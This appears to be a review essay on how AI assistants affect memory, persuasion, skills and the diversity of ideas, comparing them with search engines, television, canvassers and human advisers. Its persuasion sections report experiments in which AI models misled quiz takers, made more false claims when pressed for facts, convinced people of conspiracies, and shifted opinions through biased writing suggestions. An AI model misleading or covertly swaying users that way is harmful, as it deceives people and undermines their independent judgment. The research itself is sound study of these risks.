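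Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in a commentary on the study, argue for a more conservative interpretation. They object that the sample was small for so many comparisons, that the researchers excluded data without explaining why, and that the paper's accounts of how well people could quote their essays were inconsistent. They also criticise the EEG methods. The number of comparisons is a serious problem in this kind of research because, out of a thousand comparisons where no real difference exists, about fifty will look significant at the usual threshold. Statistical corrections can remove most of these false positives, but with about 18 people in a group they will also hide many real effects.

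Scientists quoted in Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* also warned against drawing strong conclusions from such a small experiment. The findings on ownership and memory are plausible because people generally remember their own work better than someone else's, but that explanation applies to any source of finished text.

### The same worries about Google

Search engines are an awkward standard for judging AI because psychologists had already argued that they cause similar harms. In *Google Effects on Memory* (2011), Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner had people type trivia into a computer. Those who thought the computer would erase the facts remembered more of them than those who thought it would save them. In another experiment, people remembered which folder held a fact better than they remembered the fact itself.

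Wegner had earlier developed the idea of transactive memory, in which couples and colleagues divide up what they need to remember and keep track of who knows what. Sparrow and colleagues thought the internet had come to serve the same role. In their theory, forgetting what Google can supply extends what people already did with their spouses.

The evidence is mixed. One of the original experiments found that difficult trivia questions made people slower to name the print colour of words such as "Google", supposedly because the questions had made them think of computers. A team led by Colin Camerer repeated 21 experiments from *Nature* and *Science* with larger samples, and reported in 2018 that this was one of eight that failed to replicate. The finding about saved facts has held up better, but only under some conditions. Joyce Schooler and Benjamin Storm (2021) found that people remembered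 saved information less well when they had reason to trust the computer to keep it.

That condition plausibly applies to AI too. People should be less inclined to remember an answer if they are confident they can get it again, and they have good reason to be confident when an assistant is always available. Search engines are always available too, so a large difference between the two is unlikely on this point.

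Search engines may also lead people to overestimate what they know. In *Searching for Explanations* (2015), Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil had some people search online for answers to questions such as how a zip works. These people then rated themselves better able to explain unrelated subjects than people who hadn't searched. The effect appeared even when their searches turned up nothing useful, so it can't have come from what they had read. Fisher and colleagues think people mistake knowledge they can find online for their own.

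The evidence so far is mixed on whether AI makes this worse. There is reason to expect that it would, because an assistant's answer takes even less effort to find. In the Turkish school experiment, students who had used ordinary GPT-4 didn't realise that they had learned less. But in the experiments by Melumad and Yun, people who had used a language model reported learning less than Google users reported, and their advice suggests they were right. Yu and Karatoprak Ersen found almost no difference in how much people thought they had learned, or in how certain they were of their opinions. None of these experiments repeated Fisher's test by asking people who had just used an assistant how well they could explain something they hadn't looked up.

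## Persuasion by AI compared with human persuaders and mass media

Political campaigns, partisan news channels and salespeople try to change people's minds, whereas search engines, textbooks and tutors mostly exist to inform. Researchers were measuring how well campaigns, partisan news and salespeople persuade people long before chatbots could do so too.

### What television and campaigns achieve

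After Fox News launched in 1996, American cable companies added it town by town. This let the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan compare towns that had the channel by 2000 with similar towns that didn't. In *The Fox News Effect* (2007), they estimated that its arrival raised the Republican share of the presidential vote by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points. The effect on viewers was larger, because only some people in each town watched. They estimated that the channel changed the votes of 3% to 28% of its viewers, depending on how they measured the audience.

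Ordinary campaigning seems to do less. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on contacts such as doorstep visits, phone calls and leaflets. Their best estimate of the average effect on how Americans voted in general elections was zero. Campaigns that reached voters months before an election could change their opinions, but the change faded before election day.

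In a later study, Broockman and Kalla paid regular Fox News viewers $15 an hour to watch up to seven hours of CNN a week during September 2020. By the end of the month, these viewers were about five percentage points more likely than other Fox viewers to believe that people could suffer from long Covid, and about seven points more likely to support voting by post. Two months later, most of them had gone back to Fox and most of the effects had disappeared.

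These results make sense if media change minds mainly when people get a lot of the same message. A leaflet competes with everything else a voter hears, and the voter can throw it away. The viewers who switched to CNN had agreed to keep watching. Most experiments on persuasion by AI resemble the CNN experiment more than a real campaign, because researchers pay people to read and answer a chatbot's messages.

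### Six minutes of chat and thirty seconds of advertising

Before the 2024 US presidential election, Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans chat with an AI model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, 2025). According to Science in Poland, the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards Trump. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reverses these two figures. In similar experiments with 1,530 people in Canada and 2,118 in Poland, the models moved opponents by roughly 10 points. About a third of the effect in the American experiment remained a month later.

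AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* reports that the 3.9-point effect is roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. Vargiu and Nai (2025) conclude in their commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that AI persuasion "operates on a different scale" from campaign advertising.

The comparison with advertising is weaker than it sounds, because the American experiment didn't show anyone an advertisement. The chats had four times the effect of a typical television advertisement, but they lasted about six minutes, twelve times as long. Twelve advertisements in a row wouldn't have twelve times the effect of one, but a fairer comparison would be six minutes of campaign film or conversation with a campaign volunteer. The experiment also measured how strongly people preferred a candidate, and Science News reports that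 few changed how they planned to vote.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared conversations with one-way messages. In three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models argued for positions on 707 political issues. Some people read a 200-word message by a model, while others had a conversation with the same model. The message moved opinions by about 7 points on a 100-point scale, and the conversation by about 10. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of conversations with GPT-4o remained.

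Conversations let the models say more than they could in 200 words, so the difference may come from the amount of argument rather than the exchange itself. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Even if conversation moves people 3 points more than a message that already moves them 7, the difference is one of degree.

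Others think interactive persuasion differs in kind from advertising. Rosenberg (2026), in *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*, fears that advertisers will use AI characters to find out what makes each customer hesitate and then persuade them. He points out that every salesperson knows this works better than handing over a brochure. His argument distinguishes AI from brochures and videos but not from human salespeople.

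### Debaters, canvassers and paid strangers

For several years, research suggested that AI and people were about equally persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no difference. But results varied widely between studies, seven of the twelve comparisons used single messages rather than conversations, and five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Huang and Wang's earlier analysis of 121 experiments, as summarised in *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, also found AI and people equally good at changing attitudes and behaviour.

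AI has done better in newer experiments with live conversation. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) ran an online quiz with 1,242 people, some answering questions and others trying to influence the answers. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and most chatted with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who was paid for persuading them. The researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer to each question.

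| Questions answered correctly | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Paid human | No persuader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuader argued for the right answer | 82% | 78% | 70% |
| Persuader argued for the wrong answer | 55% | 62% | 70% |

Claude was better than the human persuaders at both helping and misleading people. A second model, DeepSeek v3, did no better overall than the humans in the first experiment, but was better at misleading people.

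Claude's lead shrank as the quiz went on. On the first question, people chose the persuader's answer about 13 percentage points more often when the persuader was Claude than when it was a human. By the tenth question, the gap was about 4 points. The decline came mainly from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. When people stayed confident of the right answer despite Claude's arguments, they followed its later advice 61% of the time, compared with 73% otherwise. Staying confident despite a human persuader's arguments made no such difference. People may therefore learn to distrust a misleading AI faster than a misleading person. But they had unusually good opportunities to learn, because the persuader argued for the wrong answer on about half the questions. Users of an assistant that is usually right would have much less reason to be suspicious.

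The hardest test of AI persuasion so far compared it with experts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people, run between October 2025 and May 2026. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a policy, discussed it in writing with a person or one of several leading AI models, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. Randomly recruited human persuaders could earn a £10 bonus, and the other human persuaders could win prizes of up to £1,000.

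| Persuader | Experience or preparation | Average shift in agreement, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | A median of about 10,000 career conversations | 6.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | Another 8 hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have said | 9.7 |
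| AI | Instructions to provide information | About 13 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the policies that everyone argued about. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments was clearly better than the AI. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

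In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by about 21 pence. Maier and colleagues, however, found no significant difference in donations after AI and human advice. Their chatbot was advising people on a decision, whereas Claude had instructions to raise as much as it could. A chatbot's power to persuade may therefore appear only when someone instructs it to persuade.

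Most of the change didn't last. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 people from the policy experiments five to ten months later. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. The remaining 0.4 could easily be chance. The AI's lead had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5. Four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

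These persuaders were all strangers to the people they talked to. A friend, a family doctor or a trusted priest might be much more persuasive than a champion debater, but nobody has yet tested an AI against them in this way.

### Why the AI won

A debater's reply averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds, while the AI's averaged 294 words and took less than a second. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues therefore limited one version of the AI to about 55 words per reply and delayed each reply by about a minute and a half. That version was no more persuasive than the coached debaters.

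The limits also reduced the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, those that made more checkable claims were consistently more persuasive. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, human and AI persuaders did not differ significantly in persuasiveness.

The limits changed speed, length and the number of claims together, so the experiment can't show which of them matters. The earlier experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues provide separate evidence that the claims matter. The researchers randomly varied the models' instructions. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Instructions to appeal to people's moral values, or to draw out their experiences as some canvassers do, worked less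 well than the basic instruction to be persuasive.

Liu, Salvi and colleagues thought Claude's success might be due to its confident wording, because Claude used more words such as "completely" and "totally" than people did. In the newer experiments, the AI used fewer of these words than its human opponents and still won. Jillian Fisher, an AI researcher, suggested to Science News that facts are more persuasive from chatbots than from humans because people see humans as more fallible. That explanation doesn't fit the newer results well either, since human persuaders who made more claims were also more persuasive.

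This suggests that AI persuades in a way that a well-informed person could copy, given enough time. At the debaters' writing speed, a 294-word reply would take nearly nine minutes, and few people would wait that long. But someone speaking at an ordinary 150 words a minute could say as much in about two minutes. The AI's lead might therefore be smaller on the telephone, where people could also use their tone of voice. The experiments were all in writing, and the researchers disabled copying and pasting, so the debaters couldn't use prepared answers as a campaign worker might.

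### Personal information

Many people worry that AI will persuade by exploiting what it knows about each person, and *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) seemed to confirm this. In the study, 900 people debated subjects such as school uniforms for ten minutes against either GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age, gender and political affiliation. GPT-4 with these facts had 81% higher odds of moving people towards its side than a human opponent without them. Without the facts, GPT-4 was not significantly more persuasive than a human, and having them did not help human opponents.

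The paper originally reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with personal information than without it. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) attributed this finding to a calculation error and said the difference could be due to chance (P = 0.07). The corrected result doesn't rule out a benefit from personal information, but other experiments suggest that it adds little. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found that tailored messages from GPT-4 were no more persuasive on average than generic ones. Across the much larger experiments of 2025, personal information added about 0.4 points, and no method of using it added more than 1 point.

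*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) suggests that the findings may conflict because researchers have personalised messages in very different ways. Knowing someone's age is also a crude form of personalisation. In a conversation, even an AI with no prior information about a person can answer their objections, as a human persuader can. The experiments therefore show that knowing a person's demographics and initial opinions adds little to persuasion in a conversation, but they do not rule out an advantage from adapting the conversation to the individual.

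### When people think the persuader is human

Experiments on conspiracy theories give some of the best evidence on whether the label on an argument changes its effect. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had people describe a conspiracy theory they believed and then discuss it with GPT-4, which argued against it with evidence. The research survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) reports that belief fell by about 21% on average, with effects still present two months later.

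In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs even when the AI is perceived as human*, Boissin and colleagues (2025) tested whether this depended on people knowing they were talking to an AI. They had 955 people discuss a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief with a language model, and told some that it was an AI tool and others that it was a human expert. Both groups became less confident in their beliefs, and the label made no significant difference. Cheng and colleagues found a similar result for flattery in their source-label experiment.

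Salvi and colleagues found that people who believed they were debating an AI moved further towards their opponent's position, whether or not the opponent was an AI. But the researchers hadn't told people which kind of opponent they had, so the direction of cause is unclear. Some people may have found it easier to concede to a machine, while others may have guessed that their opponent was an AI because it argued well.

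The label results are evidence against the idea that AI persuades because people especially trust machines. They also suggest that telling people an argument came from AI won't protect them much. But a language model wrote the arguments in every group, so Boissin and colleagues couldn't test whether a real human expert would have been as persuasive.

### Better at correcting and better at misleading

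The quiz results give an estimate of how honest a persuader must be to do more good than harm. Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points when it argued for the right answer and lowered it by 15.1 when it argued for the wrong one. Human persuaders raised or lowered it by 7.8 points. On these figures, Claude would help people on balance if it argued for the right answer more than about 55% of the time. Above about 62%, it would help them more than an equally honest human. The exact percentages are uncertain, but a more persuasive source isn't always more harmful.

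Persuasiveness and accuracy can conflict. When Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. David Rand, who worked on the study, told Science News that lies weren't more compelling than the truth, but that a model asked for very many facts runs out of good ones. Another test supports his explanation, since a model told to invent information was no more persuasive than one told simply to provide it.

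People are bad at noticing when a persuader makes false claims. In the experiments with debaters and canvassers, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether people thought the persuader had made things up. People who heard more false claims were as likely to feel they had learned a lot as people who heard more true ones. This was also a problem with human persuaders. Some AI models were more accurate than the humans, while others were much less accurate.

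AI can spread false beliefs by much the same means as it corrects them. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), by a team that includes Costello, reports that AI can persuade people that conspiracy theories are true. *Dialogues on Democracy*, by Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, reports that conversations with AI made people less inclined to believe false claims of election fraud.

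### A million conversations

A large organisation can reach many people through one-to-one conversations with human persuaders. The policy conversations in the debater experiments lasted about 14 minutes, so holding one with each of a million people would take about 233,000 hours, or a year's full-time work for 130 canvassers. A national party could afford that, but its canvassers would probably persuade fewer people than an AI would, and an AI could hold all the conversations in one evening.

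AI may change persuasion most by changing who can afford it. In *Position*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) point out that when AI helps the public deliberate, each extra participant requires computing power instead of human work, and that computing costs for tasks of the same quality have fallen about tenfold a year. The same should be true when AI is used to persuade. Small charities and fraudsters could then both afford to argue their case with every potential donor.

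Persuasion by AI is a good candidate for a distinctive harm because it combines a canvasser's ability to answer objections with a broadcaster's reach. There is strong evidence that AI can hold a persuasive conversation, and it can clearly hold many at the same time. Experiments have not established how much opinions would change if it did, especially with AI models arguing on both sides.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also point out that a company whose model many campaigns use could decide which positions the model will argue for. Newspaper owners have similar power over what their papers print, but they have never been able to decide what a rival campaign's canvassers tell voters.

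### When people can look away

The effects measured in these experiments occur only if people have the conversation. Suppose a campaign offers everyone a chat that moves participants by 13 points, and one person in twenty takes part. The average effect on everyone it approached is 0.65 points, which is within the range that DellaVigna and Kaplan found for Fox News. People who take part are also likely to agree already or to enjoy arguing about politics.

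Television research has run into the same problem. In *Changing Minds or Changing Channels?* (2013), Kevin Arceneaux and Martin Johnson found that partisan news programmes had less effect on people who could switch to entertainment than on people who had to watch. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues accept that long written conversations about politics will be hard to reproduce outside a paid study. They add that the amount of content people see usually varies much more than its persuasiveness, so a mediocre message with a huge audience can persuade more people than an excellent one with a small audience.

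This objection is weaker for an assistant that someone already uses every day, because it doesn't have to attract an audience. But ordinary assistants mostly answer questions and aren't instructed to argue for a party. Luettgau and colleagues (2026) found that people learned as much about politics from conversational AI as from their own internet searches.

A chatbot could also try to persuade people who haven't asked about politics. The psychologist Jacob Teeny gave Science News the example of someone who asks a chatbot about dinner and is told that a certain dish is Kamala Harris's favourite. Product placement in films and television programmes is similar, but it happens in public.

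## Skill loss and sameness in surveys and field data

Most experiments on persuasion and reasoning last minutes, and the longer ones last weeks. Surveys and workplace records can cover months or years of ordinary use. But researchers rarely control who uses AI in these settings, which makes it harder to tell what AI has caused.

### Heavy users and low scores

Gerlich (2025), in *AI Tools in Society*, surveyed 666 people in the United Kingdom and found that heavier users of AI tools scored lower on critical thinking. He defined AI tools broadly, including virtual assistants, recommendation algorithms and decision-support systems. He recruited people partly through social media, and nearly half of them had doctorates, so they were not typical of the UK population.

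The strength of the link between AI use and critical thinking is unclear because one of Gerlich's tables gives the correlation as −0.49 and another as −0.68, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. The weaker figure fits the rest of the paper better. A correlation of −0.68 would mean that AI use alone accounted for 46% of the variation in critical thinking scores, but a statistical model that combined AI use with seven other predictors accounted for only 24%.

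In a September 2025 *Correction*, Gerlich replaced a table that duplicated another and said his conclusions were unaffected. The corrected paper still gives identical education and gender results in its analyses of critical thinking and of how often people do activities that need deep thought. These are supposed to be different outcomes, so at least one set of results is probably wrong.

Even a flawless survey of this kind couldn't show that AI makes people reason worse. In a hypothetical example, suppose AI has no effect on anyone's reasoning, and fifty strong reasoners average 70 on a test while fifty weak ones average 50. If 40 of the weak reasoners but only 10 of the strong ones use AI heavily, the heavy users will average 54 and the light users 66. The survey would find a 12-point gap that AI didn't cause.

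A third factor, such as age, could also affect both AI use and test scores. Younger people in Gerlich's survey used AI more and scored lower, but his model adjusted for education and not for age. Cognitive offloading statistically accounted for part of the link between AI use and critical thinking. This doesn't establish whether offloading came before weaker critical thinking, because people who find reasoning difficult have more reason to offload it.

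Testing the same people before they start using AI and again a few years later would help. To judge whether any harm is distinctive to AI, researchers would also have to ask how much people rely on human help. People who most often ask a friend to explain official letters might well be worse at understanding them alone.

### When office workers think less hard

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Hao-Ping Lee, Advait Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) draws on 936 examples of using generative AI at work, collected from 319 knowledge workers. People reported less critical thinking when they were more confident in the AI, and more when they were more confident in their own ability. They also said their effort had shifted from producing work towards checking it and fitting it to their needs.

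Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, link this shift to the practice students miss when AI does their work, treating both as part of the same problem. But the survey measured how hard people thought they were working, not what they could do. Someone who adds up a column of figures with a spreadsheet puts in less effort than someone doing it by hand, but may be just as good at arithmetic.

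The link with confidence may also arise because people trust AI most with easy tasks, such as shortening an email, that need little critical thinking. And a manager who trusts a deputy presumably reads the deputy's drafts less closely. The survey had no questions about trusted colleagues, so we can't tell from it whether people check AI's work less than a person's.

### Polish endoscopists on days without AI

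Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, measured doctors' performance instead of surveying them about it. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, which are growths that can become cancerous. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that marked suspicious growths on the screen, and they used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

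The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, although its true size could be anywhere from about 2 to 10 percentage points. The doctors found about the same average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, in both periods.

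The study's main weakness is that it had no centres that went without AI over the same period. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres filled the free places with patients from their waiting lists. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, so tired or hurried doctors may have missed more growths. He also doubted that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months.

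Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, was more concerned that the patients had changed. The later patients were slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age, but only by dividing patients into under and over 60. Zhou also noted that Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long the doctors spent looking, which can strongly affect how much they find.

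Two other results weaken the case that the doctors simply lost skill. When they used the AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, still below their rate without it a few months earlier. Deskilling could lower detection both with and without AI, but so could busier clinics or patients with fewer adenomas. The drop was also about 15 points among the five female doctors and only 3 among the fourteen male doctors, and it isn't obvious why AI would affect them so differently.

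Lack of practice is an unlikely cause, because the doctors still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI in the months after they started using it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when they had no AI to rely on. If so, they had lost a habit of attention, which might come back faster than a lost skill.

### Norwegian doctors before, during and after AI

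Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) planned their study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, in advance. Thirteen doctors in Norway performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three stages, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Six of the doctors had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and the others had done between 100 and 1,000. The researchers counted patients in whom a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more (a polyp is a growth that may or may not be an adenoma), so their figures aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

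| Patients in whom doctors found a growth | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after its introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues, 19 experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group's detection rate differed significantly from its starting rate. For the experienced doctors, a rough calculation from the published figures gives a range from a 5-point loss to a 2-point gain, so the study doesn't rule out a modest loss. The AI also hadn't improved the experienced doctors' results, and if they paid little attention to it, they had no reason to get worse without it.

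The results for the less experienced doctors are harder to interpret. Their last stage came an average of 17 months after their first, and ordinary practice over that time could have hidden some loss of skill. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last stage.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that their results conflict with the Polish study's because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so deskilling may wear off once the AI is gone. But a Japanese study counts against this explanation. Okumura and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed one centre for three years, with AI in half of its examination rooms. They analysed 4,712 colonoscopies and found no decline in detection in the rooms without AI. That study wasn't randomised either, and the doctors may have improved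 with time for other reasons.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. Given this and the Norwegian and Japanese results, the evidence that AI deskills endoscopists is weak. It also has little bearing on conversational assistants, because software that draws a box around a polyp doesn't explain anything or give advice.

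A human could have the same effect. Some clinics have a nurse watch the screen during a colonoscopy as a second observer, and a doctor might come to rely on the nurse. None of these studies compared doctors who had worked with AI to doctors who had worked with such a nurse.

### Pilots without the autopilot

Long before medical AI, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that operators who leave routine work to a machine lose practice, and then have to take over in the situations that demand the most skill.

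In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding which step came next and noticing that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse at these tasks.

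This study of pilots measures lost skill better than most studies of AI do, although it tested few pilots and couldn't compare them with similar pilots who had always flown by hand. It also suggests that automation harms thinking more than manual skills, which is a reason to worry about assistants, since they mostly take over thinking.

The evidence on drivers who use satellite navigation has the same problem as Gerlich's survey, since people with a poor sense of direction may use it more. Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot (2020) tried to address this by retesting their participants three years later, though only 13 came back. Those who had used satellite navigation more in the meantime had a steeper decline in spatial memory, and believing they had a poor sense of direction was not why they had started using it.

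Office software can have similar effects even without AI. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes accountants who had used such a system to automate their work for more than a decade. When their employer took it away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Margondai and colleagues accept that people relearn a skill faster than they first learned it, but add that in flying or medicine, someone may need the skill before there is time to relearn it.

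Deskilling therefore doesn't require AI, or even a machine. People can lose the ability to do a tax return after a spouse has handled it for thirty years. Assistants could still make the problem bigger because they can take over a wide range of skills, but the colonoscopy studies can't measure this difference in degree, since the software in them did only one thing.

### How good advice makes people alike

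The studies of skill measure effects on each user, but some effects appear only when researchers compare users with each other. For example, an assistant can give every user a good idea and still leave the group with fewer distinct ideas in total.

If students choose essay topics from fifty equally popular ideas, two students have a 1 in 50 chance of choosing the same one. If they all ask an assistant that suggests one idea 40% of the time and divides its other suggestions evenly among the remaining 49, that chance rises to about 1 in 6. Each student may be pleased with the suggestion without being able to see the overlap.

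In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser had about 300 people write very short stories, some with ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories with AI ideas as more original and better written, especially those by less creative writers. But those stories were also more like each other than the stories written without AI ideas.

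Later studies have mostly had similar results. *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 28 studies with a total of 8,214 participants. The work of people using AI was about a quarter of a standard deviation more creative than that of people working alone, but their ideas were almost 0.9 standard deviations less varied. The estimate for variety is based on fewer studies.

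These comparisons with unaided people can't show whether the cause is AI or having a shared source. In *Design Fixation* (1991), David Jansson and Steven Smith gave some designers an example before they worked on a problem such as designing a spill-proof coffee cup. These designers copied features of the example, including its flaws. People had made the examples, so one person's suggestion can also make many people's ideas more alike.

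A few experiments compared AI with another source that everyone shared. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2025), in *ChatGPT decreases idea diversity in brainstorming*, reanalysed experiments in which people had used ChatGPT, searched the web or relied on their own imagination. In 37 of 45 comparisons, people who used ChatGPT produced significantly less varied ideas. When asked to invent a toy using a brick and a fan, nine people using ChatGPT independently named theirs "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

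*Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation* (Anderson, Shah and Kreminski, 2024) compared ChatGPT with Oblique Strategies, a set of cards printed with cryptic prompts for artists. The 36 participants looked for ideas with each, and different participants' ideas were more alike when they used ChatGPT. In Melumad and Yun's gardening experiments, advice written by people who had used a language model was also more alike than advice written by people who had used Google.

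Google and a published set of cards also serve many people, so a shared source alone doesn't explain these results. How much of the work the source leaves to people matters more. A card that prompts an artist to work at a different speed could lead to many different ideas, and a page of search results offers several starting points. An assistant usually supplies a nearly finished idea. A human expert whom everyone consulted might do the same, but none of these experiments included one.

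### Essays, vocabulary and opinions

Choosing a different assistant may not help much. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) asked 25 language models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the answers compared time to a river or a weaver. Models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong on one set of tests, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If there are three wrong answers to choose from, random guesses would match only a third of the time. People share misconceptions too, and the study had no comparable figure for human advisers.

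*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2025) reports a study in which 118 people in India and the United States wrote about subjects such as food and festivals. With AI suggestions, the Indian participants' writing became more like the Americans'. A shared source can therefore favour one group's way of writing as well as make everyone's writing more alike.

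Opinions can converge in the same way. In two experiments with 2,582 people, Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026) had people write about social issues with an AI that suggested how to finish their sentences. The suggestions always favoured one side, and the writers' attitudes moved towards it. Similar suggestions shown as ordinary text had a weaker effect, which is some evidence that help with writing changes minds more than reading does. But the researchers biased the AI on purpose, so the experiments show that an assistant could shift opinions, not that ordinary ones do.

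There is less evidence from field data than from experiments. Yakura and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 700,000 hours of talks and podcasts and found that people said words that ChatGPT favours, such as "delve", more often after its release. This doesn't show that their beliefs also became more alike. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 41 million scientific papers and found that research using AI covered about a 5% narrower range of topics than other research. Most of that research used AI to analyse data, so the finding has little to do with chatbots. AI may also have narrowed the range by drawing scientists towards subjects with plenty of data, rather than by advising them.

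### News agencies and separate friends

The media made people's information more alike long before AI assistants. Julia Cagé, Nicolas Hervé and Marie-Luce Viaud studied French online news from 2013 and found that about a third of the text was original. Much of the rest came from news agencies or other outlets. Readers of two newspapers could easily think they had two sources when both had printed the same agency report. The effect of assistants on opinions may be no worse.

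Assistants also influence what people write, which most news reports don't do directly. Such influence isn't entirely new either, since American schools have taught generations of pupils to write five-paragraph essays, though the pupils still decide what to put in the paragraphs.

Ordinary human advisers are less likely than AI assistants to make everyone alike because their mistakes are more independent. Professions are an exception because their members have similar training. Doctors across Europe recommended bloodletting for centuries, and a patient who asked for a second opinion would often have heard the same bad advice.

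Sameness is harmful when a group needs its members to try different things. It is a benefit when everyone who asks an assistant whether a mushroom is poisonous gets the same correct answer. But suppose that twenty research teams each choose one of ten equally promising treatments, of which only one works. If they choose independently, there is an 88% chance that at least one team picks the right treatment. If they all follow an assistant that recommends the same treatment to everyone, the chance is 10%. Each team's own chance of success is one in ten in both cases, so no team gets worse advice by following the assistant.

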